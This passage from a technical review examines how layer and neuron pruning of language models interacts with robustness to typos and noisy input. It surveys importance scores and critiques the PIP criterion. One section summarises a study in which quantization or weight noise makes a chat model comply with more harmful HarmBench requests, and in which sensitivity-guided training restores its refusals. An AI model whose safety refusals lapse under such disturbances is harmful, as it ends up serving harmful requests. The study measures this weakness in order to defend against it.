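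These late-layer results don't necessarily contradict the early-layer results in Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B. When several layers restore equally much, Liu and colleagues choose the one where the clean and altered hidden states differ most. Ties are probably common, because each layer is tested on only a few copies of one prompt. If divergence grows with depth in these code models, as it does in the related models Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this rule would favour late layers even when early ones work just as well.

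### Trying to repair the damage

The adapters of Labiosa and colleagues mostly lowered accuracy on noisy GSM8K problems. The table gives the change in percentage points for the three models whose results they consider usable.

| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
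| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

They attribute this to the adapter changing the input to every later layer, including on clean text that the model already handled well. They confirmed that early adapters change the later hidden states most on clean problems. This explanation is incomplete, because adapters in the middle layers did more harm than adapters in the first five. When they retrained the adapters and added the results missing from the table, Llama-3-8B lost 12.2 points with adapters in layers 10 to 14. Their conclusion that the layers identified by patching are the worst places for an adapter is therefore only roughly correct.

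Adapting every layer also lowered accuracy on clean input, by 8.1 points in Phi-3.5, 14.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 11.4 in Llama-3-8B, about as much as on noisy input. On MMLU, where answers are short, the adapters made almost no difference. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that small errors build up over a long solution. They claim that the deepest layers are the least harmful place to attempt a repair, but don't claim to have a method for it.

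They also report a mistake that anyone testing a pruned model could repeat. Their first tests stopped each answer after 100 tokens, which cut off many solutions before the final number, and one adapter seemed to gain 7.3 points. When the limit was high enough for answers to finish, the same adapter lost 3.5 points. Pruning could also change the length of a model's answers, so a tight limit could make a pruned model look more or less robust than it is.

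After finding a key layer, Liu and colleagues adjusted one weight matrix in its feed-forward block to move the hidden states for the altered prompt closer to those for the clean one. Each edit needed only one pair of prompts, and they tested it on other prompts with the same kind of change. The edits restored about 37% of the lost accuracy on average and kept clean accuracy within one point of its original value. Editing a random middle layer still restored about 30%, so the exact location matters less than the clustering of key layers suggests.

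Suresh and colleagues placed adapters in the layers before layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and trained them to make the features of speech-recognition transcripts resemble those of clean text. The share of correct answers rose from 49.5% to 58.3% for transcripts and from 60.0% to 67.9% for clean passages. The gap narrowed by only one point, so most of the improvement was general. Still, training adapters in early and middle layers evidently isn't always harmful.

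### Putting words back together

A more direct approach is to look for the layers where a model recognises words from fragments. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models correctly spelled questions with every letter as its own token. After each layer, the researchers compared the hidden states with the model's vectors for every token in its vocabulary and noted the five best matches at each position. They counted a word as recovered if its usual token appeared among the matches.

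Gemma-2-9B recovered nearly all words, most of them in its early layers, and lost only 3.5 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter of the words early and more in its middle and late layers, and lost 35.8 points. Yang and colleagues also found that early recovery was associated with smaller losses when they compared models of different sizes within the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. But early recovery predicts losses poorly across families. For example, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 54% of the words at its best layer but lost only 2.3 points.

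To test whether the models use the recovered words, Yang and colleagues subtracted the part of the hidden state that points towards each word's token, at every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy fell sharply when they started at an early layer and hardly at all when they started at a late one. Starting early also alters more layers, so some of this difference is expected. In a more specific test, they stopped the letters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers only, and all three models recovered fewer words.

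Real noise also requires a model to ignore or correct characters. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every character of the GSM8K problems, which cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 94.1% to 43.4%. The hidden states for clean and noisy text had a similarity above 0.6 in most of the model's layers. In Qwen3-14B, some attention heads attended mostly to the real characters. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that the model filters out noise gradually as text passes through the layers, but have not established the mechanism.

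Some of the correction happens in the written answer rather than in the early layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B often wrote out a clean version of the problem before solving it, and showing it one example of this raised its accuracy to 78.8%. A pruned model that has become worse at writing long answers could lose this ability even if its early layers are intact.

### Switching off the neurons that react to typos

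The closest thing to a pruning experiment involves neurons. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, asked models to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan", with or without a typo in the definition. They scored each neuron $n$ by its extra activity on typos:

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\ s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

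Each $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation. The "split" texts are spelled correctly but have as many tokens as the misspelled ones, so neurons that react only to words being split into more tokens score low. Every model had many of the top-scoring 0.5% of neurons in its middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models had many in their late layers.

Tsuji and colleagues then set the output of these neurons to zero, which has the same effect as deleting them. The table gives the resulting losses in percentage points for six of the ten models.

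| Model | Loss on clean definitions | Loss with a typo | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 14 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7 | 11 | 4 |

Deleting the neurons that react most to typos produced a positive excess loss in only three of the ten models. Deleting random neurons reduced accuracy on clean input much less, so the typo neurons matter, but mostly for processing text in general. The three positive results are too large to be sampling error in a test of 4,900 definitions, although Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

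They also caution that their score can't distinguish neurons that correct typos from neurons that typos disturb. The same ambiguity could affect any method that compares a model's behaviour on clean and noisy text, including PIP, which compares gradients.

### What this would mean for depth pruning

If models rebuild words in their first layers, removing those layers should cause excess loss on misspelled text. The Qwen models are good candidates for testing this. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* reports that some of their early layers can be removed, one at a time, with little effect on clean tests, so pruning based on clean text could well remove them.

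Some of Llama's deeper layers can also be removed with little effect on clean text, but the studies suggest different effects on noisy text. Patching and word recovery results suggest that the important processing of noisy input happens before these layers, so removing them should cause little excess loss. However, many of Llama's typo neurons are in its late layers. Removing the layers that contain them should reduce performance more on misspelled text than on clean text if those neurons correct typos, but not if typos merely disturb them.

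The two divergence patterns also lead to different predictions about pruning. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma, removing the layers that absorb noise would let more of it through, so pruning soon after the early peak should do more harm than pruning near the end. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, removing late layers would probably reduce the final divergence, because fewer layers remain in which it can grow. This reduction would not show that the pruned model was more robust, since Llama-3-8B diverges more than Phi-3.5 and still keeps more of its answers.

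All these predictions assume that layers keep their roles after pruning, which may not be true. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned models and found that the best layers to remove depend on whether the model is repaired afterwards. Removing layers from separate parts of the network worked best without repair, but removing one continuous block was better when a simple linear map replaced the missing layers. They chose layers by their effect on perplexity and task accuracy, not robustness, but which layers matter most for typos could also depend on repair.

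## What magnitude, similarity and loss-based scores measure and what they leave out

Developers usually choose what to prune without first finding out which layers deal with noise. Most importance scores are based on the size of the weights, the change in the hidden state, the gradient of the loss, or the loss after a component is removed. If some components help a model read damaged text, they will survive pruning only if that work raises their scores.

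### Weight magnitude

The simplest scores assume that small weights matter least. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) uses this rule for individual weights, as Du and colleagues later did with BERT. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) applies the idea to structured pruning of image networks by adding up the absolute weights in each filter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, give the equivalent for layer $n$ of a transformer:

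$$I^{n}_{\text{magnitude}} = \sum_k \sum_i \sum_j \left| W^{k,n}_{i,j} \right|$$

Here $k$ runs over the layer's weight matrices, and $i$ and $j$ run over the rows and columns of each matrix.

This score uses no text at all, so the choice of calibration data can't bias it. But it also ignores how large the numbers are that each weight multiplies. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a neuron that computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If $w_1$ is 0.1 and $w_2$ is 0.5, magnitude pruning removes $w_1$. But a few entries of a large model's hidden state are about 100 times larger than typical ones. If $x_1$ is 50 and $x_2$ is 1, the first term contributes 5 and the second only 0.5. Their own score, Wanda, therefore multiplies each weight by the size of its input over all the calibration tokens:

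$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

In structured pruning, choosing weights by magnitude can do more damage than choosing them at random. Ma, Fang and Wang (2023), in *LLM-Pruner*, removed a fifth of LLaMA-7B without retraining and tested it on seven sets of common-sense and science questions. The unpruned model's average accuracy was 63%. It fell to 53% when they removed groups of weights at random and to 43% when they removed the groups with the smallest weights.

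### Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score a layer by how much it changes the direction of the hidden state:

$$\mathrm{BI}_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{X,t}\left[\frac{X_{i,t}^{\top} X_{i+1,t}}{\lVert X_{i,t} \rVert_2\, \lVert X_{i+1,t} \rVert_2}\right]$$

$X_{i,t}$ and $X_{i+1,t}$ are the hidden states of token $t$ as it enters and leaves layer $i$. The average covers every token in the calibration texts, which came from PG19, a collection of books. The score can be computed in one pass through the texts, without correct answers. Men and colleagues then delete the layers with the lowest scores. After a 27% cut, LLaMA-2-7B kept 86% of its average score over 13 tests, but its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

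Block Influence measures how much a layer changes its input, but not how later layers affect that change. In *SLEB*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2024) used a score of this kind to remove layers from two of Meta's OPT models, and perplexity rose significantly. They explain that later layers can amplify a small change, especially one made early in the network.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer can have an arbitrarily low Block Influence and still be essential to the model's accuracy. For any set of distinct labelled texts and any $\epsilon > 0$, they construct a transformer that labels every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a Block Influence of exactly $\epsilon$. Without that layer, the model labels every text wrongly. The construction needs later layers that amplify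 the low-scoring layer's small change to the hidden state. It also needs other layers that score higher because they make large changes to parts of the hidden state without affecting the answer.

A milder version occurs in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open model, has a low Block Influence, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. Hinostroza and colleagues also removed each of the 28 middle layers of three models in turn and compared the change in accuracy with the score. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would mean that a higher score always went with a proportionally larger loss. All these results are on unperturbed text, so pruning by Block Influence can remove the wrong layer even without added noise.

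### First-order Taylor scores

The third family estimates how much the loss would change if a weight became zero. A Taylor expansion approximates that change from the slope of the loss at the weight's current value. Ma, Fang and Wang use the first term of the expansion:

$$I_W = \left|\mathcal{L}_{W}(D) - \mathcal{L}_{W=0}(D)\right| \approx \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(D)}{\partial W}\, W\right|$$

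$\mathcal{L}(D)$ is the loss for predicting the next token on the calibration data $D$. If a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.02, the estimated change in the loss from removing it is 0.01. One backward pass gives the gradients for all weights, so the scores can be computed without removing anything. LLM-Pruner then combines the scores of weights that must be removed together, such as those in one attention head. In the experiment on LLaMA-7B, pruning by these combined scores kept average accuracy at 57%, compared with 43% for pruning by magnitude.

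Ma, Fang and Wang used only ten 128-token excerpts from BookCorpus, a collection of books, as calibration data. Older pruning methods usually drop the gradient term because a fully trained model's gradient is close to zero on its own training data. Ma, Fang and Wang keep it because their excerpts don't come from the model's training set. The score therefore depends on the errors the model still makes on the calibration text, and its errors on misspelled text could well be different.

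A neuron that reacts only to misspellings may have zero activation on every calibration token. The gradient for each of its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, so the Taylor score of those weights would then be zero, however useful the neuron is on other text. Their Wanda score would also be zero.

The Taylor estimate also becomes less reliable as the removed part gets larger, because it extends the slope at the current weights to zero. Kim and colleagues found that early layers received low importance scores from both the magnitude and Taylor methods, although removing those layers severely damaged the model. They therefore exempted the first four and last two layers from pruning. This might also happen to protect robustness, because some models seem to reassemble misspelled or split words in their first few layers.

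### Loss after removal

The most direct approach is to remove a component and measure the loss of what is left. Song and colleagues score layer $j$ by

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_{M_j}(w_k \mid w_{<k})$$

where $M_j$ is the model without layer $j$ and the $w_k$ are the $K$ calibration tokens. Zhong, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *BlockPruner*, use perplexity, which is the exponential of this loss and gives the same ranking. They score attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so they can remove half a layer. In both methods the rest of the model runs after the removal, so the score includes any amplification by later layers.

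A layer's importance also depends on which other layers remain. When Song and colleagues scored all the layers of OPT-6.7B once, the seven lowest were layers 3 to 8 and layer 10. The model could do without any one of these layers, but not without nearly all of them at once. SLEB therefore recomputes the scores after each removal, and it removed layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11 instead. Zhong and colleagues also found that recomputing helps. When they skipped it, the average accuracy of a pruned Qwen1.5-7B fell from 54.7% to 37.7%. But recomputing the scores to remove seven of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers takes 203 runs over the calibration set, while Block Influence takes one.

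These scores depend on the calibration text. Song and colleagues' SLEB uses 128 samples from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and Zhong and colleagues' BlockPruner uses 256 from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Song and colleagues report that switching between WikiText-2 and ordinary web text affected SLEB less than it affected three other methods. Zhong and colleagues, however, got significantly better models with Alpaca than with WikiText-2. Neither group tried calibrating on misspelled text.

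### A constructed example

The case against all the data-based scores is that they can miss a component that matters mainly on noisy text. The following example is invented, with a hidden state of only two numbers. One layer treats clean and noisy versions of the same token like this:

| Input | State entering the layer | State leaving the layer | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (1, 0.05) | about 0.001 |
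| Noisy | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0.1) | about 0.14 |

For the noisy input, the calculation is

$$1 - \frac{0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.6^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}} = 1 - \frac{0.86}{1.005} \approx 0.14$$

The noise has turned the hidden state 37 degrees away from the clean one, and the layer reduces that angle to less than three degrees. If a developer deletes the layer, the next layer receives (1, 0) on clean text instead of (1, 0.05), which is almost the same. On noisy text it receives (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0.1), so the noise is left uncorrected. A method that prunes the layers with the lowest clean scores would remove this layer early, because its score is only 0.001.

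Ordinary calibration text contains some typos, but probably too few to keep the repairing layer from being pruned. Block Influence is an average over tokens. If the next candidate for removal scored 0.02 on both clean and noisy text, the repairing layer would score higher only if more than about 13% of the calibration tokens were noisy.

Averaging causes the same problem for loss after removal. Suppose deleting a layer adds 1 to the loss only on tokens affected by typos. If 1% of tokens are affected, the average loss rises by 0.01, and another layer whose removal adds 0.02 to the loss on every token looks twice as important.

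A high score on noisy text doesn't prove that a layer repairs the noise either. If the layer had turned the noisy state by the same angle in the other direction, to about (0.37, 0.93), its Block Influence would also have been 0.14, but the state would have been further from the clean one. Measuring the loss on noisy text after removing the layer can distinguish the two cases, because removing a harmful layer should lower the loss.

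### Would real models contain such layers?

The example shows that a clean score can miss an important layer, but it doesn't show that this happens often. The components that matter on clean text probably overlap heavily with those that matter on noisy text, because a passage with typos in a tenth of its words is still mostly spelled correctly, and the model needs the same grammar and knowledge to understand it. A clean score would miss components that contribute little to this shared processing but a lot to reading the misspelled words. When researchers switched off the neurons most active on typos, most models lost at least as much accuracy on clean text as on misspelled text, which suggests that neurons this specialized are uncommon.

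*GatePrune* (2025) provides evidence that a layer's rank may depend little on the input. It ranks the attention blocks of LLaMA-13B using only their query and key weights, the matrices that determine which positions attend to which. Across the model's 40 layers, this ranking correlated at 0.91 with a cosine-based score computed on web text and at 0.85 with the rise in perplexity when each attention block was removed. If the weights alone largely determine the ranking, a few typos in the calibration text might not change it much.

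But the comparison covers only the attention blocks of one model, and every measure of importance used clean text. Even with a correlation of 0.85, a few layers could still be badly misplaced, and robustness could depend on just one of them. If importance tends to rise or fall with depth, any score that follows the trend will correlate well with it, even if it gets the exceptions wrong.

Other results show layer rankings changing substantially with the calibration text. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) compares the order in which ShortGPT removes layers for different calibration sets. With mathematics problems, ShortGPT tended to remove early layers of Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B first, such as layers 1 to 5, but with books it mainly chose layers 14 to 23. The order for Llama-3.1-8B was stable. If noise has a similar effect, it may be a problem for only some model families.

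A layer's actual importance can vary across datasets even more than its score does. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics set and lowered it by about 6% on the programming set. Cosine scores looked much the same across datasets. So a layer can be nearly useless for one kind of text and important for another, and Block Influence can fail to show it. The differences may be smaller for misspelled input, because misspelled English is much closer to ordinary English than mathematics is to programming.

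For neurons, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) come closest to the comparison needed here in *GPrune-LLM*. They ranked feed-forward neurons by an activation-based score and found a median rank correlation of 0.98 between two samples from the same dataset, but 0.62 between WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank. Both datasets are edited English prose, yet switching between them reordered many neurons, some by a long way, while others kept almost the same rank. Typos could also reorder neurons, but the size of the effect is hard to guess because typos change the spelling and not the topic or style.

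### A test that would settle it

The missing measurement is a comparison between clean texts and perturbed copies of the same texts. Liu, Saxena and colleagues define the rank drift of neuron $i$ as

$$d_i = \frac{|r_A(i) - r_B(i)|}{N - 1}$$

where $r_A(i)$ and $r_B(i)$ are its ranks on datasets $A$ and $B$, and $N$ is the number of neurons in the layer. The same formula works for layers. With clean texts as $A$ and their misspelled copies as $B$, a researcher could check whether the drift is any larger than between two random samples of clean text. The components near the cut-off deserve the most attention, since a change of rank affects the pruned model only if it moves a component from one side to the other.

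Removing each layer in turn and testing the model on clean and perturbed questions matters more than measuring rank drift, because a score can be wrong on both kinds of text. Comparing the results with the dense model's two scores gives an excess loss for every layer. A 32-layer model would need 66 test runs, including the two on the dense model, which is feasible if the model is small. If the layers with the lowest clean scores often had a large excess loss, the argument would hold in practice as well as in principle. If excess loss were small throughout, or large only in layers that already score highly on clean text, existing scores would be adequate. Since layers interact, the researcher would also need to test the groups of layers that each method removes.

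Perplexity on misspelled text would be a poor measure for this test unless it excluded the misspelled words. Random typos are hard to predict, and a model can interpret them correctly without being able to produce them. A better measure would be the model's loss on only the correctly spelled continuation of a misspelled passage.

### Similar hidden states, different outputs

A model's output can change even when pruning barely changes a hidden state. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention blocks or eight feed-forward blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct without retraining it. The table gives some of the scores.

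| Test | Dense model | Without 8 attention blocks | Without 8 feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five tests with fixed options | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K (written maths solutions) | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open (written answers to factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| Average of five generation tests | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |

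To find out why writing suffers so much more, He and colleagues removed one block at a time from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how this changed the hidden states, the logits (the raw scores the model gives each possible next token) and the probabilities computed from the logits. The hidden states and logits stayed very similar except at the first and last layers, but the probabilities often changed a lot.

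For a small change $\Delta h$ to a hidden state $h$, they derive

$$1 - \cos(h, h + \Delta h) \approx \frac{\lVert \Delta h_{\perp} \rVert^2}{2\lVert h \rVert^2}$$

where $\Delta h_{\perp}$ is the part of the change at right angles to $h$. When the change comes from deleting a layer, the left side is that layer's Block Influence on a single token. The formula helps explain why these scores are often tiny. The sideways change is squared, so a change of 5% gives a score of only 0.00125, as with the clean input in the constructed example.

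The effect on the probabilities depends on something else. If $p$ is the original distribution and $q$ the new one, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{i \sim p}(\Delta z_i)}{2T^2}$$

where $\Delta z_i$ is the change in the logit of token $i$, $T$ is the sampling temperature, and likelier tokens count for more in the variance. What matters is how unevenly the logits move. As an invented illustration, take two tokens with logits of 10 and 9, which give them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If pruning changes both logits to 9.5, the cosine similarity between the old and new logits is still 0.999, but the probabilities are now 50% each.

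To answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a model only has to score the right option higher than the others at a single step. When it writes out an answer, each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next, so an early deviation can lead to more. The Qwen model still solved a simple word problem about selling clips after four attention blocks were removed, but after eight were removed, it began a sentence and then produced long strings of digits.

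These results all come from clean prompts, so they are not evidence that pruning makes typos more harmful. They do suggest that a pruned model could answer misspelled prompts worse than the dense model even if the two models' hidden states looked much alike. The test of each layer would also need to include written answers, because a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU could miss damage that appears in them. The written test has to avoid the floor effect, since Mistral without the eight feed-forward blocks already scores zero on clean GSM8K.

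The second formula may also help predict when pruning and typos compound each other, although He and colleagues don't use it this way. It holds for any small change in the logits, including one caused by a typo. If a missing layer and a typo shift the logits in unrelated ways, their variances add, so the total divergence is roughly the sum of the separate ones. If both tend to shift the logits of the same tokens in the same direction, the total is larger than the sum. A researcher could check which case applies by recording the logits of the dense and pruned models on clean and misspelled versions of the same prompts.

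### Pruning scores and safety under disturbed weights

A second related study compares pruning scores directly with a measure of robustness, but it disturbs the model rather than its input. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether chat models keep refusing harmful requests after small changes to their weights or activations. Harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, succeeded 10.7% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 25.7% of the time when the model's weights and activations were stored in 4 bits.

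To find the layers responsible, they disturbed one layer $\ell$ at a time and measured how much the loss on safety examples increased:

$$S(\ell) = S_{\text{noise}}(\ell) + \lambda\, S_{\text{quant}}(\ell)$$

The first term is the increase after adding random noise to the layer's weights, and the second is the increase after quantizing the layer. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. These sensitivities did not consistently match two pruning scores, Wanda and SNIP. SNIP is an older score that multiplies weights by gradients, much as the Taylor score does.

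Each score was used to choose which layers to train further for robustness. Choosing by sensitivity gave the lowest or nearly the lowest success rate for harmful requests under every disturbance. Choosing by SNIP or Wanda worked well against weight noise but apparently less well against other disturbances.

This supports the idea that a score computed on an undisturbed model can be a poor guide to its behaviour when something changes, but it is only weak evidence about typos. Some mismatch between the pruning score and the sensitivity is expected anyway, because the score estimates the effect of removing weights, while the sensitivity measures the effect of altering them slightly. The outcome measured was also refusal of harmful requests, which may depend on different layers from reading comprehension.

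In a further test, Liu, Wu and colleagues added random noise to the hidden states. This is the closest link to misspelled input, since a typo also reaches the later layers as a changed hidden state. But unlike random noise, common misspellings follow patterns and appear in ordinary training text, so a model may have learned to correct them.

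## The perturbation-gradient criterion: its definition, its argument and its tests

Developers usually compute importance scores on clean text, or without any text. Perturbation-based Iterative Pruning (PIP), a depth-pruning method, uses both clean and perturbed text. Cao and colleagues published it in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. PIP compares each layer's gradients on a text with its gradients on an altered copy, then removes the layers where the two differ least. Cao and colleagues argue that scores such as Block Influence don't account for how well a model copes with varied input. But they tested PIP only on clean input, so their results don't show whether it makes a pruned model more robust.

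### How PIP chooses layers

PIP needs only a few calibration texts, usually fewer than ten passages from WikiText-2. A second language model writes an altered copy of each passage by swapping, replacing or inserting characters. The copy should stay grammatical but differ as much as possible in meaning. For example, inserting a "g" turns "The conference host welcomed attendees" into "The conference ghost welcomed attendees". Most real typos instead produce a non-word and leave the intended meaning obvious.

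For every text and copy, PIP computes the gradient of the model's loss in each layer. The score of layer $i$, which Cao and colleagues call PertImport, is

$$\mathrm{PertImport}(i) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \Big|\, g\big(\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L}(s+\delta s)\big) - g\big(\nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L}(s)\big) \Big|$$

Here $D$ is the set of calibration texts, $s$ is one of them, $s + \delta s$ is its altered copy, and $w_i$ are the layer's weights. The gradient has one entry per weight, about 200 million for a layer of LLaMA3-8B. The function $g$ reduces these entries to one number, by default their $L_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the norm of a layer's gradient is 5.0 on a text and 5.5 on the altered copy, that pair contributes 0.5 to the average.

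PIP then applies a filter that keeps any layer whose difference varies a lot from one perturbation to the next. If the standard deviation reaches a threshold $\rho$, PIP sets the layer's score to infinity. Cao and colleagues don't give a value for $\rho$, but a very low threshold would protect nearly every layer and a very high one would protect none. With only two or four calibration texts, the standard deviation is also a rough estimate.

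PIP removes the layer with the lowest score, recomputes all the scores on the shorter model with the same texts, and repeats this until it has removed enough layers. Removing seven layers takes 14 backward passes per calibration text, seven on the original and seven on the copy. A backward pass takes more computation than a forward one, but the total is still far less than for SLEB's 203 runs.

### The argument for removing low-scoring layers

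Cao and colleagues support the score with a theorem. They claim that removing the parameters whose gradients differ least between the original and the altered text best preserves a pruned model's robustness. They define robustness as the model's ability to distinguish the two texts, rather than its invariance to the change. Even if the theorem held, it would therefore support claims about changes that alter meaning, such as "host" to "ghost", but not about harmless typos such as "thakns".

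The proof also uses a weak form of discrimination, measured by how far apart the model's two outputs are, whether or not either is correct. A damaged model whose output changed wildly with every edit would score very well on this measure.

The derivation begins with two imaginary training steps. One copy of the model takes a step on the original text and ends up with weights $w'$. Another takes a step on the altered text and ends up with weights $w''$. Cao and colleagues then approximate the difference between the output $f$ of the second model on the altered text and that of the first model on the original:

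$$f(s+\delta s;\, w'') - f(s;\, w') \approx \nabla_s f \cdot \delta s + \sum_{i,j} \big(\nabla_{w'_i} f\big)_j \,\big(w''_i - w'_i\big)_j$$

The first term on the right is the effect of changing the text. The second is the effect of the two models having different weights, and only this term depends on the gradient differences. In practice, a single pruned model reads both texts and has trained on neither, so $w''$ equals $w'$ and the second term is zero. PertImport doesn't measure the remaining term. The derivation therefore describes how differently two texts would train a model, which may have little to do with how differently one model responds to them.

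The approximation also requires $\delta s$ to be vanishingly small. It is a straight-line estimate, which works well close to the starting point but can be badly wrong further away. For the function $x^2$ at $x = 1$, such an estimate predicts that a step of 0.01 raises the value by 0.02, which is almost exactly right, but it predicts a rise of 6 for a step of 3, when the true rise is 15. Text can't change by a vanishingly small amount. Replacing "host" with "ghost", for example, swaps one learned vector for another, and PIP looks for edits that change the meaning a lot. If an edit changes the number of tokens, the two inputs have different dimensions, so there is no vector $\delta s$ to put into the formula.

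Cao and colleagues next turn the approximation into an upper bound:

$$\big|f(s+\delta s;\, w'') - f(s;\, w')\big| \le \big|\nabla_s f\cdot\delta s\big| + C \sum_{i,j} \Big|\big(\nabla_{w_i}(\mathcal{L}(s+\delta s) - \mathcal{L}(s))\big)_j\Big|$$

where $C$ is a constant. An upper bound limits how large the difference can be, but the theorem needs its typical size. To get this, they assume that the difference follows a uniform distribution, so that its average is half the bound. They present the assumption as one that loses no generality, but it does a lot of work. Suppose removing one layer leaves a bound of 10 and removing another leaves a bound of 8. Under the assumption, the average differences are 5 and 4, so the first removal looks better. Without it, the actual differences could just as well be 1 and 6.

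The last step compares removals by deleting one term from the sum and leaving the others unchanged. But removing a layer changes the hidden states that enter every later layer and the gradients that flow back to every earlier one. PIP recomputes its scores after each removal for this reason.

The conclusion follows if all of these assumptions hold. For example, if three parameters have gradient differences of 1, 3 and 6, removing the first leaves a sum of 9, while removing the last leaves 4. The printed proof mistakenly uses a rival parameter with a smaller gradient difference, when its inequality requires a larger one. That error is easy to correct, but the assumptions are a more serious problem. Because of them, the theorem gives a reason to try the score but doesn't guarantee that it works.

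### Norms in place of gradients

PertImport also differs from the theorem in how it compares the two gradients. The theorem subtracts them entry by entry and sums the absolute differences, while PertImport subtracts only their lengths, which discards their directions.

Take two invented layers with two weights each:

| | Gradient on original | Gradient on altered copy | PertImport | Length of the difference | Sum in the theorem |
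|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Layer B | (3, 4) | (3.3, 4.4) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Layer A's gradients point in opposite directions, so training on the two texts would change its weights in opposite ways. But both gradients have length 5, so Layer A's score is zero and PIP would remove it first. If the layers were ranked by the theorem's sum, Layer B would be removed instead.

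In general, the difference between two lengths is never greater than the length of the difference:

$$\big|\,\lVert a \rVert - \lVert b \rVert\,\big| \le \lVert a - b \rVert$$

A high PertImport score therefore guarantees that the gradients differ, but they may not be similar even when the score is low. PIP removes layers because their scores are low, so it relies on the score where it is least informative. Using the length of the difference between the gradients would fix this, but would require storing one gradient while computing the other.

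PertImport may also depend more on the size of a layer's gradients than on the perturbation. If the altered text made every layer's gradient exactly 10% longer, each score would be a tenth of the layer's ordinary gradient norm, and PIP would rank the layers as if it had used only clean text. Real perturbations won't affect all layers so evenly, but comparing PertImport with the plain gradient norm would show how much the altered copies add.

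Another weakness of gradient norms is that they can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives the example of an attention head, whose attention scores depend only on the product of its query and key weights. Multiplying the query weights by ten and dividing the key weights by ten leaves every output unchanged, but makes the gradients for the query weights ten times smaller and those for the key weights ten times larger.

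A single pair of weights illustrates the effect on PertImport. If the query weight is 2, the key weight is 3, and the slope of the loss with respect to their product is 1 on the original text and 2 on the copy, then the gradients are (3, 2) and (6, 4), and the score is about 3.6. If the weights are 20 and 0.3 and the slopes are unchanged, the product is still 6, but the gradients become (0.3, 20) and (0.6, 40), and the score rises to 20.

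Kim proves that this kind of rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads in a standard attention block by raw gradient norm, provided no gradient is zero. In one experiment, two versions of an ELECTRA model made identical predictions on the SST-2 sentiment test before pruning. Each then lost its 22 lowest-ranked heads, and the two sets of removed heads differed in four places. One pruned model scored 94.8% and the other 50.9%, about chance.

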